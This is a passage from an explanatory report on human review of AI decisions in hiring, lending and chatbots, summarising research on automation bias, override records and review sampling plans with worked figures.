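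The recruiter would have seen the same 200 people if there had been 500 good applicants and the agent had missed 320. Reviewing the invited applicants, however carefully, can correct only the 20 weak invitations. Somebody has to read rejected applications to learn anything about the good applicants the agent missed.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Someone who reviews rejections needs to know what the job requires, which may differ from what the advertisement lists. An applicant without the usual job title may have done the same work under another name, and a person who does the job is more likely than a general recruiter to recognise this.

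The reviewer also needs to know which criteria predict performance. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a long line of research in which structured assessments, which ask everyone the same job-related questions, predicted performance better than CVs or unstructured interviews. It also cites a 2017 study by Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who overrode job-test scores hired people who left sooner. A recruiter's feeling that somebody "fits" is therefore a weak reason to override an agent. Several recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed relied on such feelings more than before, because they no longer trusted CVs that applicants had polished with AI.

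Sex, race and disability can influence a decision even when an application does not list them explicitly. Wilson and colleagues signalled race on their test CVs through names and membership of groups such as a Black student union or a Mexican American heritage club. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) examines how a language model treats CVs that mention a disability. A career gap can be a proxy for childcare or illness. A reviewer who knows these proxies can ask whether the agent would have rejected the same applicant without the club or the gap.

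Finally, the reviewer needs to know what the tool was built to measure. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a system recommends candidates for recruiters to contact. It was trained on whether earlier candidates responded positively when a recruiter approached them about a job, so a high score is more a prediction of interest in the job than of performance in it. The recruitment platform that Aka and colleagues studied scores each CV on keywords, but 21% of the applicants who completed an AI interview there had listed at least one required programming skill in which the AI found no proficiency.

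### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether recruiters pay less attention when their AI is better. The idea is based on a simple model in which checking an applicant takes effort *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. The model assumes that a recruiter who checks always finds the right answer. The recruiter checks only if the AI puts the chance that the applicant is good between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, the recruiter follows the AI without checking whenever it puts that chance below 20% or above 80%. A more accurate AI leaves fewer applicants in the middle, so the recruiter checks less often and misses errors that they would have looked for with a less accurate AI.

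To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their ability was known. Dell'Acqua paid the recruiters by the hour, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

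The recruiters worked with no AI or with one of three AIs, and their instructions stated how accurate it was. They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32, without 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
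|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 20 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI or a better one. But the 75% and 85% groups' rates of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The 75% group did better on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, but this result was only borderline significant.

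Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI. With the two better AIs, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement. According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the 75% AI also improved as they learned to work with it, but the evidence is weak, since their lead over recruiters without AI was about three points in both halves of the task.

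On a simple count of correct decisions, recruiters with high-quality AI, low-quality AI and no AI did about equally well, and those without AI did slightly worst. Popular accounts have overstated the study's findings. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) criticises Ethan Mollick for writing in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than the other two groups.

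Collins also compares the recruiters with the AIs working alone. The 85% AI would have made about 11 more correct decisions in every 100 than the recruiters who used it, so their overrides introduced many more errors than they corrected. Overrides by the recruiters with the 75% AI made almost no difference overall. On this evidence, the recruiters with the better AI would have done best to follow it every time, at least on a prediction task where they had no information it lacked.

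The cause of the extra effort is unclear too. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Collins suspects this wording may have mattered more than the accuracy figures, and expects the finding on time to hold up better than the one on accuracy. If the wording was the cause, an employer could buy the better AI and still encourage reviewers to make the extra effort by describing its weaknesses more bluntly.

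In another experiment, *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested what to tell reviewers by asking people to select applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some were told that it could make errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but those told about their responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although this correlation doesn't prove that checking caused the better choices.

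Employers often remind recruiters that they are accountable, but this experiment suggests that explaining how the system goes wrong would help more. A warning may work only when people have something to check the AI's advice against. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals had no documents to compare with the advice, and a warning about bias didn't seem to help. Kupfer and colleagues also recommend giving reviewers less condensed data, which conflicts with the habit of forwarding AI summaries.

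### Following a racially biased AI

Wilson and colleagues studied a bias that can be seen only across many decisions. They recruited 575 people in the US through an online research platform and got usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for each job. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the researchers had selected these four CVs to be about equally good. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. In most rounds, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI.

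The table shows how often participants chose more White than non-White applicants for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner:

| AI's recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Participants who chose mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favouring White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favouring non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
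| Always favouring White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Always favouring non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no racial preference of their own in these jobs, but matched the AI's moderate preferences almost exactly. When the AI always favoured one group, they also favoured that group about 90% of the time, or about 85% of the time in low-status jobs.

The design made it easy to follow the AI. Since the four applicants were about equally good, participants lost nothing in quality by using its advice to break the tie. In the extreme versions, the AI recommended both applicants from one group, so anyone who accepted both chose a majority from that group. The researchers also left out the 15% of rounds in which participants chose the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. This may have made participants look slightly more compliant than they were.

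In the European Commission's experiment, where the applicants differed in ability, professionals followed the AI only slightly more often than chance. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how often people would follow an AI that recommended a clearly worse applicant. But many real applicants are about equally good, and a biased AI recommendation can then determine which of them get interviews.

Taking an implicit association test before screening the CVs seemed to reduce stereotyped choices. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Among participants who took it first, preference for Black and Hispanic applicants in high-status jobs was about 13 points higher. For Asian applicants, the change was in low-status jobs, where preference for them was 13 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant. The test also shifted choices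 between high- and low-status jobs in general, and the experiment didn't show that it weakened the AI's influence.

Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and a low opinion of the AI didn't reliably protect participants from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as low quality still became much less likely to choose mostly White applicants for high-status jobs when it always favoured applicants of other races. An employer can't rely on sceptical or experienced recruiters to notice such a bias one shortlist at a time, and has to compare how often the agent selects applicants from each group.

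### People, AI and both at a Danish job portal

Field data from Denmark are more favourable to human review. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through this list or skip it, then search the database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

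Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women's CVs that led to contact by the share of men's CVs that did. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to be contacted, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely.

| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' own searches, without looking at the AI's list | 0.81 |
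| Recruiters' picks from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| Picks from the list and later searches together | 0.85 |

The combination gave the most balanced result, even though recruiters couldn't see candidates' names, photos or sex. Hiding those details hadn't made the AI's list balanced. Some of the system's training data came from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos, and Kaya and Bogers think the system may have learned those recruiters' preferences.

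The advantage of the combination over recruiters alone is less certain than it looks. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard a vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the list, their judgement removed part of the imbalance, raising the ratio from 0.71 among its top recommendations to 0.79 among the people they picked from it.

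The ratio also doesn't take qualifications into account. If most vacancies were in trades with few women, women would be contacted less often even if recruiters chose fairly. But occupations don't explain everything, because Kaya and Bogers also compared candidates within each job category and found that men were over-represented in 85% of them. Jobindex, where Kaya works, doesn't know who was hired, so the study can't show whether the more balanced lists were also better.

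Recruiters saw about 106 CVs for each vacancy, fewer than one in a thousand of those in the database. Their review could improve the balance among the people they saw, but it couldn't help a suitable woman whom neither the AI nor their own search had found.

### When an agent holds the interview

Interviews are the best example of large-scale held review, because an agent can question thousands of applicants and leave each decision to a recruiter who later reads or listens to the interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In every group, human recruiters then decided whom to hire based on the interview and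 a standardised test.

AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. But recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview, and technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of these interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

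The experiment is good evidence that an agent can gather information for a person to judge later. It doesn't measure how well people catch an agent's mistakes, because the recruiters judged applicants' answers, not a verdict from the agent.

Aka and colleagues came closer to testing that. The platform they studied, micro1, employs two of them. Its agent interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and gives recruiters a report that rates each skill. In the first of two experiments, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed the interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted from CVs alone. Recruiters with the report chose people with lower keyword scores but stronger skills.

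In the second experiment, 25,536 applicants for a junior programming job were asked to take the AI interview, and another 8,957 went through ordinary CV screening. About 54% of the finalists from the AI interview group passed the last interview, compared with 34% from the CV screening group. With only 35 finalists in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

These recruiters seldom opened the recording or transcript, so they were reviewing the agent's ratings. The ratings seem to have been sound on whether an applicant had shown any ability in a given skill, since an independent developer who read 60 transcripts agreed with the AI in 96% of cases. The developer didn't check finer distinctions, such as between junior and mid-level, on which a shortlist may depend.

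The larger problem was that 75% of invited applicants never completed the interview. Recruiters could have shortlisted any of these 19,133 people but in practice ignored them. After Aka and colleagues accounted for CVs and background, dropouts appeared no less likely to pass than applicants who finished. The finishers may have been keener to find work, since even those who failed the interview were more likely than the dropouts to report a new job five months later.

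*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a related field experiment. As Aka and colleagues summarise it, requiring a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the number of people who continued their application by about 53%, and put off women and the best-qualified applicants most. The applicants who dropped out were out of the running as if they had been rejected, but there was no decision for anyone to review.

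### A review plan for 2,000 applications

The employer from the earlier example, whose agent invites 200 of 2,000 applicants and rejects the rest, can check the screening without reading every application. It should send the invitations at once, because a mistaken one leads only to an unnecessary interview, and hold all 1,800 rejections for a week so that it can still reverse them. The delay does rejected applicants little harm, since recruitment usually takes several weeks anyway.

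During that week, reviewers read 600 applications:

| Applications | Number | Who reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections closest to the cut-off | 100 | People who do the job or manage it |
| Rejections with features the agent may misread, such as foreign diplomas, career gaps or a mention of disability | 100 | Recruiters who have passed a test on such cases |
| A random sample of the other 1,600 rejections | 300 | Experienced recruiters |
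| A random sample of invitations, mixed in with the rejections | 100 | All of the above |

This takes 60 hours at six minutes each, compared with 200 hours for all 2,000. Three reviewers can finish in five days if each reads 40 a day, which leaves them half of each day for other work.

Reviewers should see the original application and the hiring manager's criteria, but not the agent's score or decision. The pile should include applicants the agent invited as well as those it rejected, so that reviewers don't assume everyone was rejected and can see how strong the successful applicants were. If a reviewer would invite someone the agent rejected, a second person decides. Planting a few errors in the pile shows how often reviewers miss them.

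The random sample of 300 is large enough to find most common faults. If a fault affects 1% of the 1,600 rejections, or 16 people, reviewers who catch 70% of the affected cases in the sample have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

Suppose the random sample turns up nine confirmed wrong rejections. At a catch rate of 70%, the sample probably contained about 13. That suggests roughly 70 among the 1,600, though the number could plausibly be from 30 to 130. The employer invites the nine applicants and looks for something they have in common. If six described their experience in military terms, for example, the employer can search for similar applications and read those too.

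If the nine have nothing in common, the employer could read the other 1,300 rejections. That would take 130 hours and recover about 39 good applicants, or one for every three hours and twenty minutes of reading. An employer that struggles to fill its vacancies might find this worthwhile. One with plenty of good applicants may not, even though the wrongly rejected applicants would still be harmed.

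Somebody should also compare invitation rates between groups, using data that the reviewers don't see. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and the agent invited 120 men and 80 women, the women's rate would be two-thirds of the men's. US guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The employer should then keep holding the rejections until it knows the reason for the gap.

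The agent then interviews the 200 invited applicants. If technical faults are as common as in the Philippine experiment, about 14 of them will have a disrupted interview. A recruiter should offer those people, and everyone else who doesn't finish, another attempt or a conversation with a person. If 100 applicants finish, recruiters can read every transcript before looking at the agent's ratings, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. Someone should also listen to the full recordings of ten of these interviews, chosen at random, to find out what the transcripts and summaries left out.

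## Human review in lending

A reviewer of credit decisions gets feedback on only some mistakes, and often months later. The lender eventually learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have.

### From the score to the decision

When somebody applies for a loan, the lender's software gathers data on income, debts and past repayments, and a model turns them into a credit score. An AI agent may gather some of the data, for example by reading payslips and bank statements, so an error can enter before the scoring starts. The lender approves applicants who score clearly above a cut-off, refuses those clearly below it, and refers the rest to an underwriter, the employee who judges credit risk.

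Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin interviewed people who work in lending in Germany. Their paper, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), describes a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision. Front-desk staff help customers apply and can see their scores, but have no authority over green or red cases.

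A clear signal can still be wrong. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed unable to get a mortgage until a caseworker agreed to process their application manually. Their income had fallen only temporarily, which a rigid rule could not take into account. They got a manual review because the adviser asked about them, and another adviser might have accepted the system's answer.

The institute also found that nobody had a complete view of the process. Some employees didn't know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI, though most systems still ran on fixed rules. An underwriter who doesn't know which information the system used can't tell whether a fact about the applicant is already part of the score.

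Underwriters can override the system in both directions. In a low-side override, they approve somebody below the cut-off, such as an applicant who has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. In a high-side override, they refuse somebody above it, perhaps because the employer on the payslip doesn't exist. Underwriters may also change the loan's amount, interest rate or length, which can matter as much to the borrower as the approval.

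### What an underwriter needs to know

An underwriter first needs to be able to check income. They should notice when the salary on a payslip doesn't match the deposits in the bank account, and know that a self-employed person's turnover isn't income. They need the original documents to do this, not just an agent's summary.

Underwriters can also collect soft information, facts about a borrower that are hard to put into a standard form. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes notes by loan officers at a Chinese lender. One officer recorded that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. A model that only counts lawsuits would overstate this client's risk. Another officer wrote that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest.

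The underwriter must also know which grounds for refusal are lawful. US federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, among other characteristics. An underwriter who refuses a woman because she might have children breaks that law even if her score was low enough to justify refusal.

Finally, the underwriter must be able to state the true reason for a refusal. Under Regulation B, US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. "Internal standards" and failure to reach a qualifying score aren't sufficient explanations. Suppose an agent refuses an applicant for having too much debt. The underwriter finds that the agent counted one loan twice, but upholds the refusal because the applicant's income can't be verified. The letter must then give unverifiable income as the reason, or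 the applicant may pay off a debt that wasn't the problem. An underwriter who can't explain a high-side override (refusing an applicant the agent would approve) in such a letter probably shouldn't make it.

### When discretion improves credit decisions

The bankers in the European Commission's experiment would have done better to follow the AI, but they couldn't gather information the AI lacked, which real lenders often can do.

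*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment on 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores business customers and recommends a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, the service gave about half of the companies, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limits, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. None of the companies knew about the experiment.

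Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among the companies with the slider than among those without it. The improvement came almost entirely from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for customers that were listed on a stock exchange or active on social media, presumably because the model already had most of the useful information about them.

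Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the companies with the slider got worse payers. They may have accepted this risk to win business, since their orders also grew much more than the other group's. The sales department might not consider this a mistake, even though it would be one by the standard of a credit model that predicts only late payment.

The companies without the slider could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It lasted only a few months, and the loans were short-term and interest-free, so the results may not apply to a 25-year mortgage. Costello also sits on an advisory board for the company that runs the service.

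Chen and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary lending, a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and had let an AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers more, and the AI refused so many applicants that the company brought back loan officers. An officer now reads the AI's report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision.

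The researchers examined about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, officers lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at a lower interest rate (14.5% instead of 18.2%). The researchers estimate that the company earned about half a yuan less per 100 yuan lent than it would have on the AI's terms. Officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but a small number of very bad results lowered their average.

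This figure doesn't show that the company should have followed the AI's refusals. For loans that the AI would have refused, the researchers calculated the AI's profit as if the company had lent anyway, on terms the AI supplied. They also assumed that borrowers would have repaid the same share of the principal at the AI's higher interest rate. Some might have defaulted or gone to another lender, in which case the estimate is too favorable to the AI. The sample contains only approved loans, so it can't be used to assess high-side overrides that ended in refusal.

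The study is more useful for showing when officers did better or worse:

| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution to profit, per 100 yuan lent |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that family members would support the borrower | +0.9 |
| The officer explained a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| The officer wrote long comments | +0.5 |
| The officer had personal ties or was under pressure to meet targets | −0.6 to −1.1 |
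| The application was complex or the officer didn't know the industry | −0.7 to −1.4 |
| The officer was probably tired | −0.2 to −0.4 |

These are correlations, so officers may have written more about borrowers who were already good prospects. But the pattern is plausible. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, which encouraged them to approve loans quickly. In July 2024, it began to judge officers explicitly on defaults as well. Soft information then became more valuable, and most of the conflicts of interest did less harm, but complexity and tiredness did more harm.

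*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters with an algorithm, but did not test human review of the algorithm's decisions. In a randomised experiment at a large US car lender, loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

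Lenders tend to send exactly those loans to people. The three studies suggest a better rule, which is to refer an application when an underwriter can find out something that isn't in the model's data. A privately owned firm with few public records may be worth a phone call. An application with five existing loans and three sources of income is complicated, but if all the figures are already in the file, the model will probably combine them better than an underwriter would. Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning model on more than 30,000 Chinese business loans and found similar strengths and weaknesses. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that work, the officers used less of the standard data than the model did and gave too much weight to conspicuous items.

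A yellow light shows only that the score is near the cut-off, so it doesn't make this distinction. A lender could add a second question, such as whether the applicant's income has recently changed for a reason the data don't show.

How a lender asks for a review may matter too. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). This is consistent with the evidence against frequent overrides, since an officer can question a recommendation and still accept it.

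The distinction between hard and soft information is also changing. Costello and colleagues found no benefit from discretion where customers had social media accounts, and an agent built on a language model can now read a lawsuit or interview an applicant. After each major change to its system, a lender should therefore measure again what its underwriters add.

### Late defaults and missing outcomes

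Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a month, approves 600 and refuses 400. It earns $1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $6,000 on each default. It breaks even at a default rate of 1,000 / 7,000, or about 14%. The refused applicants include 100 self-employed people with sound accounts, whom the model scores too low:

| Applicants | Number | Would default | Profit from lending to all of them | Does the lender see the outcome? |
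|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 30 (5%) | $390,000 | Yes, eventually |
| Refused: self-employed, sound accounts | 100 | 5 (5%) | $65,000 | No |
| Refused: others | 300 | 75 (25%) | −$225,000 | No |

The lender sees the 30 defaults and may tighten its criteria to avoid them, but it doesn't see the $65,000 a month it loses by refusing good self-employed applicants. Those applicants can't prove they would have repaid.

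Overrides make the record more lopsided. If an underwriter approves 40 of the self-employed applicants, about two will default and the lender will earn $26,000. The lender can check these low-side overrides against how the loans turned out. But if the underwriter also refuses 20 ordinary applicants on a hunch that proves worthless, the lender forgoes about $13,000 and sees only one fewer default. An underwriter judged only on defaults can always improve their results by refusing more people.

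Low-side overrides can also look worse than they are. A 10% default rate among them would be twice the rate among ordinary approvals, but still below the 14% at which the lender starts to lose money.

Costello and colleagues point out that most lending data contain no record of good borrowers whom a lender refused. Lenders can get such data by approving a few applicants they would otherwise refuse. If the lender lent to 50 of the self-employed applicants, chosen at random, it would expect to earn $32,500. If they turned out to be as risky as the other refused applicants, it would lose about $37,500. Defaults also harm borrowers, so lenders should do this only with small loans to people close to the cut-off. They can instead check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who found no other loan will be missing, and the rest may have borrowed on different terms.

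Lenders learn slowly whether the loans they approve will be repaid. Suppose a lender approves 600 loans a month, of which 30 normally default, three within three months and 12 within a year. Then its agent starts misreading payslips, and the default rate on new loans doubles. After three months, the first month's loans will have produced about six defaults instead of three. Even without a fault, about one month's loans in 12 would produce six or more defaults in that time, so the lender might reasonably wait for more evidence. By then it has approved 1,800 loans with the fault, and 90 more of them than usual will default. A reviewer who compared a sample of payslips with the agent's figures could have found the fault in the first week.

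### Second looks and mortgage checks

US lenders normally have 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant their decision. This gives them time for a second look, a form of held review in which another underwriter reviews a refusal before the notice goes out.

Reviewing all 400 monthly refusals in the example would take 133 hours at 20 minutes each. Reviewing only the 100 self-employed applicants would take 33 hours and could recover most of the $65,000. The lender would first have to discover that this group was worth reviewing, so it should also review a random sample of the other refusals.

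The 30 days are a legal limit, and most applicants need an answer sooner. If the agent refuses an application on the second day, the lender could give the second underwriter three working days and keep the rest of the period for obtaining missing documents. The lender should also use a fixed rule to decide which applicants get a second review. If branch staff can choose, they may pick people they know, and Chen and colleagues found that officers contributed less to profit when they came from the same town as the borrower.

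Second looks can't catch wrong approvals, since the reviewer sees only refusals. To catch those, mortgage lenders do quality control both before and after closing, when the borrower signs and the lender pays out the money. Before closing, a reviewer can still stop a loan based on a forged payslip. After closing, lenders review loans in batches. The reviewer can check the borrower's income with the employer again, but the borrower already has the money.

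Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, tightened its loan review requirements in 2023. It began to require that lenders review a minimum number of loans before closing, equal to 10% of the previous month's closings or 750 loans, whichever was fewer. It also shortened the deadline for reviews after closing from 120 days to 90.

As with Utah's monthly samples of prescription renewals, reviewing a fixed percentage protects the smallest organisations least. If a fault affected 1% of loans, a lender that closes 300 a month and reviews a random 10% would have only about a 26% chance of including an affected loan among the 30 it reviews. A lender that closes 7,500 would review 750 and almost certainly include several. A small lender that uses the same agent as many others would benefit from sharing its findings with them through the supplier.

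Ninety days is a long time for an agent's misreading of documents to go unnoticed, but waiting for defaults would take much longer. Mortgage quality control also leaves out applicants the lender refused. A lender that does both second looks and quality control can find errors in both refusals and approvals, provided that somebody compares the results. For example, an agent that misreads self-employed people's accounts may wrongly refuse some of them and approve others who can't afford the loan.

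### Overrides without records at Earnest

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations. The attorney general objected to the human overrides as well as the company's AI models, though most news about the case concerned the models.

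In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its settlement with Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that ordinary underwriters could override the company's models on both approvals and prices until 2018. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any such exception. According to the settlement, the underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them, and no procedure for recording their decisions. An underwriter could, for instance, offer better terms to someone who worked at a leading law firm, even if the model's score meant a higher rate. The office also alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different results.

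Without records, Earnest couldn't have worked out which overrides were sound. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest built one of its later models partly to replicate earlier lending decisions. If so, an underwriter's preference could have kept affecting applicants long after the underwriter stopped reviewing applications.

The reasons Earnest gave for refusals were also a problem. Employees had to choose them from a menu that sometimes lacked reasons the models used, such as the applicant's school or type of degree. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. When the software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision, so having a person in the process didn't make the explanation true.

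The settlement allows Earnest to keep using human judgement. The company must train its underwriters in fair-lending law, assess their decisions every year and introduce controls to prevent unlawful overrides. It must also keep records of those decisions for at least four years and be able to check that the reasons in each refusal notice are accurate. A useful record of an override would contain the model's recommendation, the underwriter's decision, the fact that justified the change and, for approved loans, whether the borrower repaid.

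The case also shows why reviewing overrides alone isn't enough. According to the attorney general, until 2023 Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders. Those applicants never reached the stage where an underwriter might have considered them.

### What bank supervisors expect

US supervisors' guidance on how banks should manage credit models leaves out most AI agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced most of their 2011 guidance, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but covers other AI and traditional statistical models.

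The guidance can therefore cover only part of the process for a single loan application. It covers a neural network that calculates the score, but not a language-model agent that reads the applicant's bank statements or a simple rule that refuses anybody with an income below a set amount. A bank could follow the guidance closely for the score and still have weak checks on the agent that supplies the data for it. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems themselves, and CRA reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

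Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't binding, and the agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But it contains a useful standard, "effective challenge", which means criticism of a model by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. An underwriter who overrides the same error every week has the expertise but may lack the influence, so the bank needs somebody who collects such overrides and can have the model corrected.

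British and international officials have questioned how much a human reviewer can do. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed how AI agents are changing finance in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*. She said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does (Seers, Reuters, 2026). She went on to say that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability may be necessary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Members of an industry group that advises the Bank had raised a similar concern in February, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

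In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 practices for using AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*, 2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the Board's proposals on oversight take account of the limits on how much people can review at scale. In May, officials from the Board and the Bank of England had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026).

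None of this is advice to stop reviewing loans. The Financial Stability Board suggests that a bank's directors could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas, and wants staff to learn to recognise automation bias. Breeden's examples were payments and trading, where an agent may act many times before a person can read the first transaction. A lender about to refuse an applicant usually has days to check the decision, so it has time for a person to do so, at least where that person might learn something new.

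## Human review of conversational agents

A chatbot's reply takes effect as soon as somebody reads it, whereas a lender can hold a loan refusal for days. The reader may act on the reply at once or write something back that shapes the next one.

### Why a conversation is hard to review

Suppose 0.2% of an agent's replies contain a serious error. If the errors are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. In practice, they often aren't independent. An agent that misreads a patient's dose in its third reply may repeat the mistake in later ones, and the patient will start to write as if the wrong dose were correct.

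Harm can also build up when no single reply looks wrong. A question about how many tablets come in a packet is ordinary, but it can be a warning sign from someone who wrote an hour earlier about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that the warning signs may be spread across separate conversations that each look harmless. The company therefore has a model write "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can take into account later. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns.

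In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% where someone else was at risk. The company didn't publish the starting levels, so readers can't tell how many unsafe replies remain. Summaries of the conversations scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A human reviewer who read a summary instead of the conversation would base their decision on any mistakes in it.

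An organisation therefore has to choose whether its reviewers read single replies, whole conversations or everything a person has written. The more they read, the more they can understand, but the longer it takes and the more it intrudes on the person's privacy. It also has to choose when they read. Three health projects made that choice differently:

| Design | Example | What the reviewer can still stop | What reaches the person unreviewed |
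|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | AMIE at Beth Israel, a Boston hospital | The rest of the conversation | Each reply, until the reviewer interrupts |
| Held review | Google's study with patient actors | The diagnosis and advice | Questions and remarks |
| Review after sending | Therabot, a therapy chatbot | Later replies and, with luck, the consequences of earlier ones | Every reply |

### A physician watching every chat

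*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of live supervision at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. AMIE, a medical agent from Google, interviewed 100 adults by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor.

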